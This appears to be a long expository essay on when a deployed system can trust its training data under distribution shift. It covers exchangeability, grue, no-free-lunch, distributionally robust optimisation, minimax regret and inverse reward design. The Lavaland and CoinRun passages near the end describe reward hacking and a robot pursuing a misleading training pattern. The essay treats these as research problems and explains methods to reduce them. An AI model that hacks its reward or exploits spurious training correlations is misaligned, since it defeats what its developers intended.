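Here F is a possible distribution for a single observation, F^∞ is the distribution of an infinite sequence of independent draws from F, and μ is the person's credence over the possible F. Anyone who judges that the order of the observations doesn't matter must therefore reason as if one fixed but unknown distribution produced every observation, past and future.

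Trusting a deployed system by default means judging that swapping a training example with a case it meets later wouldn't change the probability of the whole sequence of training examples followed by later cases. The training examples can't establish this, because they would look the same whether or not the next case is different. The judgement has to come from knowledge of how the data arose. If 10% of a camera's training images show night scenes but the camera will run round the clock, someone who knows this can't regard all its images as exchangeable. They might still regard the night images as exchangeable with each other, and the day images likewise, which statisticians call partial exchangeability.

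*Six Statistical Senses* (2022) describes the key assumption as observations sharing a distribution, "or rather, that we have no evidence to claim that they don't." This is very close to trusting the training data by default, but a lack of evidence means little if nobody has looked for any. Later data can also count against the assumption. *Testing for concept shift online* (2020) applies the betting method to it using exchangeability martingales, which can detect both label shift and concept shift, but only after some of the changed data have arrived.

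The theorem also fails for finite sequences, as *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences* (2025) notes. Suppose someone draws two balls, without replacement, from an urn that holds one white and one black. The two orders are equally likely, so the draws are exchangeable, but if the first ball is white, the second must be black. Exchangeability alone therefore doesn't ensure that the next case will resemble the last. The problem is small for a short stretch of a very long exchangeable sequence, which is how most people would picture a system's inputs.

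People have doubted the i.i.d. assumption for as long as it has existed. Leibniz objected in his letters to Jacob Bernoulli that causes change, so probabilities do too. Vovk, who has studied such assumptions since the 1980s, admires the algorithms built on them but is still uncertain whether they are the right place to start.

### Grue

Someone who judges that the order of observations doesn't matter must still choose how to describe them. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this in 1955 with the invented word "grue". An object is grue if someone observes it before a certain time t and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined before t is both green and grue, so both words fit every past observation. But someone who projects "green" expects the next emerald after t to be green, while someone who projects "grue" expects it to be blue.

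Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since a speaker who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green". His own solution was to prefer words with a history of successful predictions. This is sensible, but it again relies on past success.

The swap of cats and dogs follows a grue-like rule, as does a revision of diagnostic criteria on a smaller scale. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one lesson philosophers draw is that there is no general principle that the future resembles the past, and each inference relies instead on a specific resemblance. The correction methods for covariate shift and label shift fit this view because each relies on a different property of the data staying the same.

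### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which Wolpert and Schaffer published in the 1990s, seem to show that no way of extrapolating is better than any other. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with eight kinds of oatmeal, each hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. Suppose a learner has tasted six kinds and must predict whether each of the other two is tasty. Whatever it predicts, it will be right about both kinds in one of the four possible cases, about exactly one kind in two cases, and about neither in the remaining case. If the four cases are equally likely, every learning algorithm has an expected error of 50% on the untasted kinds, even one that predicts the opposite of every pattern it has seen.

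The result depends on that equal weighting, which critics regard as the worst possible assumption for learning. It implies that however many bowls the learner tastes, its prediction about a new kind is no better than a coin toss. Wolpert answered that nobody can rule out such a universe in advance, and that a different weighting could just as easily favour a rival algorithm. He concluded that anyone who uses an algorithm has to justify the weighting under which it does well.

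Sterkenburg and Grünwald put the burden of proof back on Wolpert, whose claim that all algorithms are equivalent depends on the uniform weighting, for which he gives no good reason. They also doubt that objective probabilities can meaningfully be assigned to possible learning problems. A weaker theorem still holds, that every algorithm that uses only data does badly in some situation where another does well. They therefore justify standard algorithms relative to a model, the set of candidate rules that the user supplies along with the data. This is a good defence of training methods, but it leaves the user responsible for the assumption that the model also suits the deployment.

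Another reply is that real problems are not uniformly distributed. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. Random data can rarely be compressed much, since the chance that a random string has a description at least k bits shorter than itself is at most 2^(1−k), or about one in 500 for ten bits. In most of the real datasets they tested, trained networks compressed the labels by far more than ten bits, which rules out random labelling with very high confidence. Language models also gave higher probability to simple sequences, even before training.

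So an error rate of 50% on everything new is too pessimistic for the real world. But this evidence shows only that real data have patterns a network can learn. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish such problems from failures on out-of-distribution inputs. A preference for simplicity can also favour the wrong pattern. In CoinRun, "head for the right-hand wall" is at least as simple as "find the coin".

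### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff induction, an idealised method from 1964, turns the preference for simplicity into a prior. It gives every program of K bits a starting weight of 2^−K and predicts using the programs that fit the observations so far. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), it needs only the assumption that the environment has some kind of structure. The observations don't have to be i.i.d. A program can output day images for a year and night images from then on, so the method can learn a change in the data as it would any other pattern.

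In the simplest case, where a fixed program determines every observation, a short argument limits the number of mistakes:

1. The weights of all the programs add up to at most 1.
2. At each step, the method predicts whichever next bit has more weight behind it. If the prediction is wrong, at least half of the remaining weight belonged to programs that are now ruled out.
3. The true program always fits, so the remaining weight never falls below 2^−K, where K is the true program's length.
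4. The method can therefore make at most K mistakes, however long it runs.

The bound doesn't limit when the mistakes happen or how much harm they do. A grue-like program that switches to a new rule at some arbitrary step around the millionth needs about 20 extra bits to specify that step, so it starts with roughly a millionth of the weight of the program that never switches. If the world does switch, the method will keep using the old rule until it fails. That may be only one mistake, but it could come at the first high-stakes decision. A program could even give the right answers while errors do little harm and a wrong one once they do a lot. Dropping the i.i.d. assumption therefore doesn't remove the difference between training, where a wrong answer usually does no harm, and deployment, where it may be a disaster.

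The method doesn't solve Goodman's riddle either, because a program's length depends on the programming language, and a language could have a short command for "grue". No one can run the method exactly, since no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general.

### Losses that nobody can undo

The basic rule offers a choice between acting now and settling for caution, but often a system can also wait. In the original example, suppose that a day's delay costs 1 and reveals whether the data have shifted. The system will then act if they haven't, at an expected cost of 2, and be cautious if they have, at a cost of 10. Waiting costs

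1 + 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 10 = 3.4

which is less than the 3.9 for acting at once. Economists call this advantage option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Here waiting is worthwhile as long as the delay costs less than 1.5.

The calculation assumes that an error is permanent. If the operator could repair any error the next day, reducing the loss from 100 to 10, the expected loss from acting at once would be only 0.39, and waiting would be a waste. The same estimated probability of a shift can justify trusting the training data when a system drafts an email that someone will read before sending, and waiting when it is about to delete the only copy of a file. Waiting also has no value if it will bring no new information. When the only way to learn is to act, a small, reversible trial is better than either full trust or delay.

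### One policy in many copies

A developer usually chooses one policy for thousands of copies of a system, and a shift that affects one may affect them all. Suppose that 1,000 copies each make one decision, with the original error rates and a 5% chance of a shift. If shifts affect the copies independently, there will be about 39 errors, give or take 6. If one shift affects every copy, there will be about 20 errors 95% of the time and about 400 the other 5%. The average is 39 in both cases, so if every error carries a loss of 100, the rule gives the same answer.

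Errors often cost more when they come together. Suppose that a support team can deal with 100 errors, and each one beyond that costs 1,000 instead of 100. Independent shifts would almost never produce that many. A common shift would produce about 300 errors too many, which adds

0.05 × 300 × 900 / 1,000 = 13.5

to the expected cost of each decision. Acting now costs 17.4, more than the 10 for caution, although each copy is as accurate as before. A developer who judged one copy at a time would miss this.

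Correlation also makes a shift easier to notice. A developer who starts with 20 copies and stops the release after three or more errors will catch a shared shift more than 99% of the time and stop an unshifted release less than 1% of the time. Stopping the release keeps the remaining 980 copies from making the mistake. The method works only if the developer finds errors quickly and the early copies meet the same conditions as the later ones.

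### Losses too large or too uncertain to average

For extreme losses, the expected-loss rule can depend almost entirely on a guessed probability. A one-in-a-million chance of losing a billion adds 1,000 to the expected loss from acting, while a one-in-a-billion chance adds only 1. If the cautious option has an expected loss of 10, the rule forbids acting in the first case, while in the second the added risk hardly matters. Both probabilities are too small for any practical number of random checks to tell them apart. Always choosing caution doesn't solve the problem, because holding back may also have a tiny chance of causing the disaster, as when an emergency system shuts itself down.

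If losses have no upper limit, the expected loss may have no finite value. Suppose there is a 1/2 chance of losing 2, a 1/4 chance of losing 4, a 1/8 chance of losing 8 and so on. Each possible loss adds 1 to the expected loss, so the sum grows forever. A developer can cap the losses or set a separate limit on the probability of catastrophe, but then has to defend that choice.

A milder version of the problem arises with ordinary losses when the credence is vague. If an operator can say only that the chance of a shift is between 1% and 30%, the expected loss from acting is between 2.4 and 13.4. Caution has an expected loss of 10, so the operator can't use the rule to choose between acting and caution until someone narrows the range. Under minimax reasoning, the operator doesn't need a single credence and chooses the policy whose worst case is least bad, which in this example is caution.

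## Planning for the worst distribution

Minimax reasoning, which doesn't require a credence in a shift, can also guide the choice of a model. One can picture it as a game. The developer picks a model h from the available models H. An imaginary opponent then picks the deployment distribution Q on which h does worst, from a set U of distributions around the training distribution P. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) looks for the developer's best move:

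min over h in H of [ max over Q in U of E_Q[ℓ(h(x), y)] ]

The part in brackets is the model's worst-case loss. If U contains only P, this is ordinary training, so the default of trust amounts to DRO with the smallest possible set. If U contains every distribution, the opponent can put all the probability on one input that the model gets wrong, so every imperfect model has a worst-case error rate of 100%. Most useful sets lie in between and contain every Q within some distance δ of P, called the radius.

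*Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) describes a decision maker who accepts that the true distribution belongs to a known family but doesn't know which member it is. The drawback of planning for the worst member is that it gives full weight to a disastrous distribution in the family, however unlikely that distribution is.

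### When the worst case changes nothing

Planning for the worst distribution can leave the choice of classifier unchanged. Suppose the opponent can make any example at most three times as likely. If a model errs on 5% of P, the opponent triples the weight of those errors and reduces the weight of the correct answers to compensate, so the worst-case error rate is 15%. A model that errs on 8% has a worst-case rate of 24%. The opponent triples every model's error rate, up to a limit of 100%, so the ranking doesn't change.

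Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved this for sets that use an f-divergence as the distance:

D(Q‖P) = E_P[ φ(q/p) ]

Here φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. (It is usually written f, hence the name.) Choosing φ(t) = t ln t gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In effect, the opponent gives each example a weight r = q/p. The weights must average 1, and the average of φ(r) must be at most δ. The proof runs as follows:

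1. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the opponent gains nothing by treating one error differently from another. Because φ is convex, equal weights also use up the least of the radius. The opponent can therefore give every error the same weight r₁ and every correct answer the same weight r₀.
2. If the model's error rate on P is e, its worst-case error rate is e · r₁, for the largest r₁ that satisfies e · r₁ + (1 − e) · r₀ = 1 and e · φ(r₁) + (1 − e) · φ(r₀) ≤ δ.
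3. The only property of the model in these conditions is e. Hu and colleagues show that the worst-case rate rises with e until it reaches 100%, after which all models tie.

With the Kullback–Leibler divergence and a radius of 0.5, as in the paper's experiments, error rates of 5% and 8% become worst-case error rates of about 38% and 45%.

Two companion theorems cover the smoother losses that developers usually train with instead of the error rate. With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any function, worst-case training with the standard losses still leads to the best classifier for P. With limited data and a model that outputs a single number, it reaches the same solutions as normal training with a steeper loss, which makes the model more sensitive to outliers. In the experiments with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, this kind of worst-case training had a higher ordinary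 error rate than normal training on all eight datasets, though on one the difference was only 0.1 points.

One theorem implies that a developer who fears a shift but knows only its maximum size should pick the same classifier as one who expects no shift. This seems to be the closest published result to a game-theoretic argument for trusting the training data. But the theorem only ranks models, and a worst-case error rate of 15% may still be a reason not to deploy the best of them.

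The ranking can also change if the model may abstain. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.1 for an abstention. A model that always answers and errs on 5% of P has an average loss of 0.05. A model that never errs but abstains on 60% of inputs has an average loss of 0.06, which is slightly worse. If the opponent can triple any weight, the first model's loss rises to 0.15, while the second's can't exceed 0.1 even if it abstains on every input. The theorem doesn't apply here because the loss can take three values instead of two.

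The theorem also doesn't cover inputs outside the support of P, such as night images for a camera model trained only on daytime images, because P gives those inputs no weight for the opponent to increase.

### An opponent who chooses the mix

The result depends on letting the opponent reweight each example separately. Suppose that 95% of the data come from a common group and 5% from a rare one. Model A errs on 2% of the common group and 62% of the rare one, so its average error rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 62% = 5%. Model B errs on 8% of both. The better model depends on what the opponent can change:

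| What the opponent can change | Worst case for A | Worst case for B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 8% |
| The weight of any example, up to three times | 15% | 24% |
| The rare group's share, up to three times | 11% | 8% |
| The rare group's share, without limit | 62% | 8% |

An opponent who can reweight individual examples can put more weight on a model's errors in any group. If the opponent can change only the rare group's share of the data, increasing that share also puts more weight on the examples in that group that the model gets right. Changing the share doesn't affect model B's error rate, because its errors are spread evenly across groups. Model B is better whenever the rare group makes up more than 10% of deployment.

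Hu and colleagues attribute their theorem's result to the opponent having too much freedom. They propose letting the developer define the groups, perhaps by when or where the data was collected, and letting the opponent change only the groups' shares. On a letter-recognition dataset where the groups were the classes, this reduced the worst-case error rate from 36.6% to 22.5% but raised the ordinary error rate from 14.3% to 19.3%. So the game-theoretic case for trust is strongest when a developer has no idea where a model's errors might cluster, but developers usually have some idea, as with day and night images.

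### Training for the worst group

The extreme version, in which the opponent can choose any mix of groups, is group DRO. The worst mix always consists of a single group, because an average of several groups' losses can't exceed the largest of them. The developer therefore minimises

max over g of E_{P_g}[ℓ(h(x), y)]

where P_g is the distribution within group g. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested this on three tasks in which a misleading pattern holds for most training examples. In Waterbirds, the model must tell waterbirds from landbirds, but only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, it must recognise hair colour, and few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, it must judge how two sentences are related, and words such as "never" usually accompany a contradiction. The accuracies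 on the worst group were:

| Task | Ordinary training | Group DRO, usual settings | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

With the usual settings, group DRO helped on only one task. As with importance weighting, the method has little training error left to reduce once a large network fits every training example. Stopping early prevents the perfect fit, but that alone doesn't explain the improvement, since ordinary training with early stopping got only 6.7% right on the worst group in Waterbirds.

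Compared with ordinary training at the usual settings, early-stopped group DRO lowered average accuracy by 4.1 points on Waterbirds, 3.0 on CelebA and 1.1 on MultiNLI. A developer who uses it gives up this accuracy to protect against a change in the mix of groups. The trade brings no benefit if the mix in deployment matches the training data, and the protection covers only changes in the groups that somebody thought to label.

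Recent work has tried other groupings. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) groups patients by which medical tests they have had. Each group's share of the training data reflects how often doctors ordered that combination of tests, which can change as medical practice does. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups a language model's training problems by difficulty, so that plentiful easy problems don't dominate the average. This helps if the problems in deployment are harder but of the same kind, but a new kind of problem may not fit any of the groups.

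### Moving examples instead of reweighting them

A developer can represent inputs that P lacks by letting the opponent move examples. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one into the other. With a Wasserstein radius of 0.05, the opponent can move every example by 0.05, or 10% of them by 0.5.

The opponent can raise a classifier's error rate most by moving the correctly classified examples that are closest to an error. Suppose model A errs on 5% of P, and a further 20% of examples lie 0.5 away from an error. With a radius of 0.05, the opponent can move half of that 20% into error, for a worst-case error rate of 15%. Model B errs on 8% of P, but its other examples all lie at least 2 away from an error, so the opponent can move at most 2.5% of examples into error, for a worst case of 10.5%. Model B therefore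 has the lower worst-case error rate, although it is less accurate on P.

*Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020) gives the general rule. It compares models on the fraction ρ of examples each is closest to misclassifying, where ρ is the lowest worst-case error rate any available model can achieve. The best model is the one for which those examples are, on average, farthest from being misclassified. The rule's usefulness depends on how distance is measured. If it is measured by how many pixels differ, moving the coin in CoinRun is a tiny change, so a small radius includes that shift. But the same radius also includes countless other changes to a few pixels that will never occur.

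### An opponent who chooses the labels

*Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias* (Liu and Ziebart, 2014) treats covariate shift without labels from Q as a game. The mix of inputs in Q is known, and the opponent chooses only the probability of each label given the input. This choice must reproduce certain averages from the training data, such as the average brightness of images with a pedestrian. The loss is −log p̂(y|x), where p̂(y|x) is the probability the model gave the correct label, so confident mistakes produce a very large loss.

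The developer's best move has the form

p̂(y|x) ∝ exp( [p(x)/q(x)] · s(x, y) )

where s(x, y) is a learned score for label y, and the symbol ∝ means that the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. If P and Q have the same inputs, the ratio is 1 everywhere and this is ordinary logistic regression, a standard simple classifier.

Suppose that the scores favour "pedestrian" over "no pedestrian" by 3. With a ratio of 1, the probability of a pedestrian is 95%. If night images have gone from 10% of the camera's images to 50%, their ratio is 0.2, and the same scores give a probability of 65%. If the training data had no night images at all, the ratio is zero and the probability is 50%. (In practice, the scores would also change, because the developer fits them anew for each Q.)

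For given scores, the ratio changes how confident the model is but never which label ranks first. Confidence matters if the model can abstain. With a penalty of 0.2 for abstaining, the model should answer at 95% confidence but abstain at 65%. In this game, planning for the worst case makes the model more cautious away from the training data.

Liu and Ziebart show that importance weighting is the special case of their method in which the developer assumes that the reweighted training averages also hold in deployment. *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) uses a similar restriction for training data from several sources. It takes the mix of inputs from unlabelled deployment data and lets only the relation between inputs and outputs vary.

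Grünwald and Dawid showed that, under broad conditions, the forecast with the lowest worst-case log loss is the member of the permitted family with the highest entropy, which explains why the predictions become so vague. For example, a forecaster might know only that each image in a set contains 0, 1 or 2 pedestrians, with an average of 1. The forecast with the highest entropy gives each number a probability of 1/3, and its loss is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits whatever the true distribution. Any other forecast has a higher expected loss if the three numbers are equally likely, so no forecast has a better worst case. Liu and Ziebart's classifier likewise has the highest entropy on Q that the training averages allow.

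If those averages carry little information, the predictions will be too vague to use. *Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift* (Liu, Fathony and Ziebart, 2017) adds more averages to restrict the opponent. In a synthetic example, moving from simple to more detailed averages reduced the loss on Q from 0.74 to 0.53, where a constant 50% guess would score 1. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) extends the approach to other losses. Each added average allows more confident predictions, but the developer has to assume a little more about what carries over from training.

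### Choosing the radius

Critics of DRO can fairly ask how the radius is chosen, since the resulting decision can depend heavily on it. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) illustrates this with a purchasing problem. A buyer pays 1 for each unit ordered and loses 20 for each unit of demand that the order fails to cover. Demand always lies between 0 and 1. With a radius of zero, the buyer trusts past data and orders the 95th percentile of past demand. With a Wasserstein radius of 1, any distribution of demand in that range is possible, so the buyer ignores the data and orders the maximum. If the 95th percentile is 0.4, this order is two and a half times as large.

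One way to choose the radius is to make it large enough that the set contains the true distribution P with high probability. *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that with N examples in d dimensions, such a Wasserstein radius shrinks only in proportion to N^(−1/d). In ten dimensions, halving the radius takes about a thousand (2¹⁰) times as much data. The paper proposes using knowledge of causes to define a smaller set. But a radius chosen this way allows only for the difference between a finite sample and P, not the difference between P and Q.

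Other methods set the radius by past performance. The purchasing paper tries a range of radii and checks how often the computed worst-case loss covers the actual loss on held-out batches, doubling the largest radius if none does so often enough. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) trains a model to predict a suitable radius for current conditions from past forecast errors e, using the loss

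(τ − 1{e ≤ ρ}) · (e − ρ)

where ρ is the predicted radius and 1{e ≤ ρ} is 1 if the radius was large enough and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.9, a radius that is too small costs nine times as much as one that is too large by the same amount, which pushes the prediction towards a radius that covers 90% of errors. A separate penalty on size keeps it from growing without need.

*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) suggests taking a first guess from conformal prediction, a method that uses past errors to set the width of a prediction interval. It warns that the resulting set may not contain the true distribution. All these methods are better than picking a number by intuition. They can adapt to shifts like those in the record, but they can't account for kinds of shift absent from it.

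Groups make the radius easier to judge. For one common divergence and a small δ, Hu and colleagues show that the worst-case error rate equals

average error rate + √δ × (standard deviation of the error rate across groups)

For model A this is 5% + √δ × 13.1%, and for model B it is 8%. The two are equal when δ is about 0.053, which corresponds to a rare-group share of 10%. Someone who knows the deployment may be able to tell the developer whether that share might double from 5%.

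### Regret instead of loss

Even with a sensible set, the opponent may choose a distribution on which every model does badly. Planning for it then sacrifices performance elsewhere for almost nothing. Minimax regret avoids this by comparing each model with the best available model for the same distribution:

regret of h on Q = E_Q[ℓ(h(x), y)] − min over h′ in H of E_Q[ℓ(h′(x), y)]

The developer picks the model with the smallest worst-case regret. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, give an example with two possible distributions. In one, a quantity is always 0.1. In the other, it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The developer must choose 0.3 or 0.6 as an estimate, and the loss is the squared error:

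| Estimate | Loss if always 0.1 | Loss if 0 or 1 | Worst-case loss | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Minimax regret picks 0.3, while distributionally robust optimization (DRO) picks 0.6. DRO's choice lowers the loss by 0.03 in the noisy case but raises it by 0.21 in the other. No estimate could have had a loss below 0.25 in the noisy case, so most of the worst-case loss was unavoidable.

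Using minimax regret can also lead to a poor choice. In another of their examples, one model has losses of 0.5 and 0.9 on two distributions, and a second has losses of just over 0.5 and 0.4. Most people would choose the second, but the first is the minimax regret choice. A third model has losses of 0 and 1, so regret on the first distribution is measured against a loss of 0. This makes the second model's worst regret just over 0.5, slightly higher than the first model's 0.5.

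Agarwal and Zhang also prove that, if no example becomes more than B times as likely, a model trained on n examples can come within an amount proportional to B/√n of the lowest possible worst-case regret. Allowing for a threefold increase in likelihood instead of none therefore takes about nine times as many examples to keep the same bound. *Beyond IID* (2022) studies worst-case regret over distributions within a fixed distance of the historical one, and *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (2025) studies it over Wasserstein sets.

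The choice between loss and regret also affects whether a system should act at all. In the example from the expected-loss calculation, acting has a loss of 2 if nothing has shifted and 40 if something has. Suppose caution has a loss of 30 either way. Minimax loss selects caution, since 30 is less than 40. Minimax regret selects acting, since its worst-case regret is 10 (40 − 30), while caution's is 28 (30 − 2).

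With these losses from acting, an operator following minimax loss should act only if the loss from caution exceeds 40, and one following minimax regret only if it exceeds 21. An operator minimising expected loss would use the same cutoffs if they assigned a shift a probability of 100% and 50% respectively. Both rules are too cautious for anyone with good evidence that harmful shifts are rare.

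## What the developer's choice of training data tells the system

The developer is more like a partner to the system than like the imaginary opponent in distributionally robust optimisation. The developer wants the system to do well in deployment, usually knows something about how it will be used, and chose the training data and objective with that in mind. Those choices are therefore evidence about deployment, which gives the system a reason to trust its training. No single work seems to make this argument for trusting training data, but one can assemble it from research on assistance games, in which a person and a machine work toward the same goal.

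Bayes' rule shows how strong the evidence can be. Suppose half of a company's cameras work only by day and half work round the clock. Its developers leave night images out of the training data 80% of the time for a daytime camera and 10% of the time for a round-the-clock one. If a model's training data contain no night images, the probability that its camera will work only by day rises from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) ≈ 89%.

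The inference holds only if the developers chose the images deliberately. If they used whatever images they had, night images would be missing equally often for both kinds of camera, so their absence would not help tell the two apart. Much of the internet text that language models learn from is closer to data used because it was available. The examples developers later write to teach a model how to respond to users are better evidence of what the developers expect.

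### Assistance games

An assistance game has two players, a human and a robot (which can be any AI system). Both receive the same payoff, but only the human knows what it depends on, so the robot has to learn this from what the human does. The simplest version is called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, define it by the list

⟨S, {A^H, A^R}, T, {ℛ, r}, P₀, γ⟩

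S is the set of world states, and A^H and A^R are the actions open to the human and the robot. T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions. ℛ is the set of possible reward functions, and r is the true one, which only the human knows. P₀ gives the starting probabilities of states and reward functions. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The human and the robot both try to maximise the expected discounted sum of r.

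Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from someone's behaviour and assumes that the person isn't acting for an observer's benefit. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who helped to develop assistance games, explained on the podcast AXRP how those games differ. A robot that watched someone's morning routine and adopted the inferred reward would wash its own face and try to drink coffee, whereas a robot in an assistance game would have the coffee ready for the person. The person in the game also has a reason to act in ways that inform the robot, because its later actions affect them both.

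### The designed reward as evidence

A developer who trains a system and then releases it plays an assistance game with two turns. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) analyses the case in which the developer sees a training environment and writes a reward function that produces good behaviour there. The robot then has to act in a new environment that the developer hasn't seen. On the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell imagined a company that fills a warehouse with imitation living rooms and adjusts a household robot's reward until the robot tidies them properly.

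A robot that took the reward literally would maximise it in every home. In inverse reward design, the robot treats the written reward as an observation about what the developer wants, made in the context of the warehouse. Each route ξ that the robot can take has a list of features φ(ξ), such as the number of steps on grass. Its true reward is w*ᵀφ(ξ), the sum of the features multiplied by their true weights w*. The developer doesn't write down w* exactly, but some other weights w̃ that work in the training environment M̃. The central assumption is that developers tend to choose weights that lead to truly good behaviour in training:

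P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp( β · E[ w*ᵀφ(ξ) | ξ ~ π(ξ | w̃, M̃) ] )

Here π(ξ | w̃, M̃) is the probability that a robot with the written weights takes route ξ in training, so the expectation is the average true reward that those weights earn in training. β represents the developer's skill. The developer picks weights at random when β is zero and almost always picks the best ones when β is high.

Bayes' rule turns this likelihood into a probability for each possible set of true weights:

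P(w* | w̃, M̃) ∝ [ exp(β · w*ᵀφ̃) / Z̃(w*) ] · P(w*)

P(w*) is the prior, and φ̃ is the average of the features over the robot's routes in training. Z̃(w*) sums the same exponential over every design the developer could have written. Computing it exactly requires solving a planning problem for each design, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it. One of their approximations in effect treats the written reward as β demonstrations of good behaviour in the training environment.

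### Grass and lava

A case with two possible designs illustrates the formula. Suppose each step lowers the reward by 1. In training, the robot can reach its target in six steps on dirt, or in four steps, two of them on grass. The developer penalises grass, so the robot takes the dirt path. In reality, either grass is harmless or each step on it does damage worth 3.

The dirt path has a true reward of −6. The path over grass has −4 if grass is harmless and −10 if it isn't. With β = 1 and a robot that always follows its written reward, a developer would penalise grass with probability

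e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁴) ≈ 12% if grass is harmless

e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻¹⁰) ≈ 98% if it is not

The penalty raises the probability that grass is harmful from 50% to about 89%, so the robot has good reason to keep off grass in new places too.

Suppose the robot meets lava in deployment but there was none in training. Every training route has a lava count of zero, so the true weight on lava is multiplied by zero wherever it appears in the likelihood. "Lava is harmless" and "lava reduces the reward by 10" fit the developer's choice equally well, so each keeps its prior probability. This holds even if the developer wrote down a weight for lava, because that weight never affected anything the developer saw. A rule for lava that the developer wrote deliberately but didn't test therefore has no effect on the result either.

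Suppose a detour around the lava carries a penalty of 2, and crossing harmful lava carries a penalty of 10. The robot's decision then depends on its prior probability that lava is harmful. At 50%, the expected penalty for crossing is 5, so the robot detours. At 10%, the expected penalty is 1, so the robot crosses. The break-even probability is 20%. A robot that plans for the worst case detours at both probabilities, because crossing might incur the penalty of 10.

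Averaging gives even less protection if the unknown terrain might be good. In Hadfield-Menell's example on AXRP, the lava might, for all the robot can tell, be a magic carpet that carries it straight to the gold. If lava is equally likely to give a reward of -10 or +10, its average value is zero and the robot drives in.

### Planning for the worst reward

For this reason, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine the inference with risk-averse planning. The robot draws a set of possible true weights w₁, w₂, … from the posterior and chooses the route whose worst-case reward is highest:

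ξ* = argmax over ξ of Σ over states s in ξ of [ min over i of wᵢᵀφ(s) ]

This has the same form as distributionally robust optimisation, but the unknown is what the developer wants instead of how often each input occurs. The formula takes the worst case separately at each step. The researchers also tried one set of weights for the whole route, which worked less well. A single sample then had to include the worst case for every terrain, and they could draw only a limited number of samples.

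The worst case also depends on a reference point, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change behaviour in training, so the data can't determine the constant. For example, path A might score five points above path B in one sample and one point below it in another. If the robot measures rewards relative to path B, the worst case for A is −1 and the robot takes B. If it measures them relative to A, the worst case for B is −5 and the robot takes A. Someone has to choose the reference point, and that choice determines what the robot does by default when it is very uncertain. If the reference is the starting position, the robot tends to stay put. If it is the average features from training, the robot tries to reproduce the kind of route it took in training. The average features did best in a preliminary comparison.

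### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid of dirt, grass, targets and sometimes lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The researchers counted the share of runs in which the robot entered lava, and compared their method with a robot that took the written reward literally. There were four versions:

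- In the side-effects version, the robot could recognise lava, but the developer had never considered what it was worth.
- In the reward-hacking version, two sensors agreed about every terrain in training. In the test, lava looked like a target to one sensor and like grass to the other.
- In the raw-observation version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each square. The developer's reward came from a linear regression on 1,000 examples of the familiar terrains.
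- In the classifier version, a program first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, and the reward depended on the label.

In the first two versions, the method reduced both side effects and reward hacking. With raw observations, it also kept the robot away from lava, although nobody had told the robot that lava existed. The classifier version was much harder for every method because the robot had to reason from the classifier's labels. The classifier had no label for lava, so it was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as a target.

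The reward-hacking version resembles CoinRun, where the coin and the right-hand wall always appeared together in training. A robot using inverse reward design would give weight to both explanations and, if possible, go to a target that satisfied both. The method requires the set of possible rewards to include the right one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it would probably fail in Lavaland if the robot could describe terrain only by its colour values, because no linear reward on those values would come close to the true one. A risk-averse robot also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold that wasn't in training.

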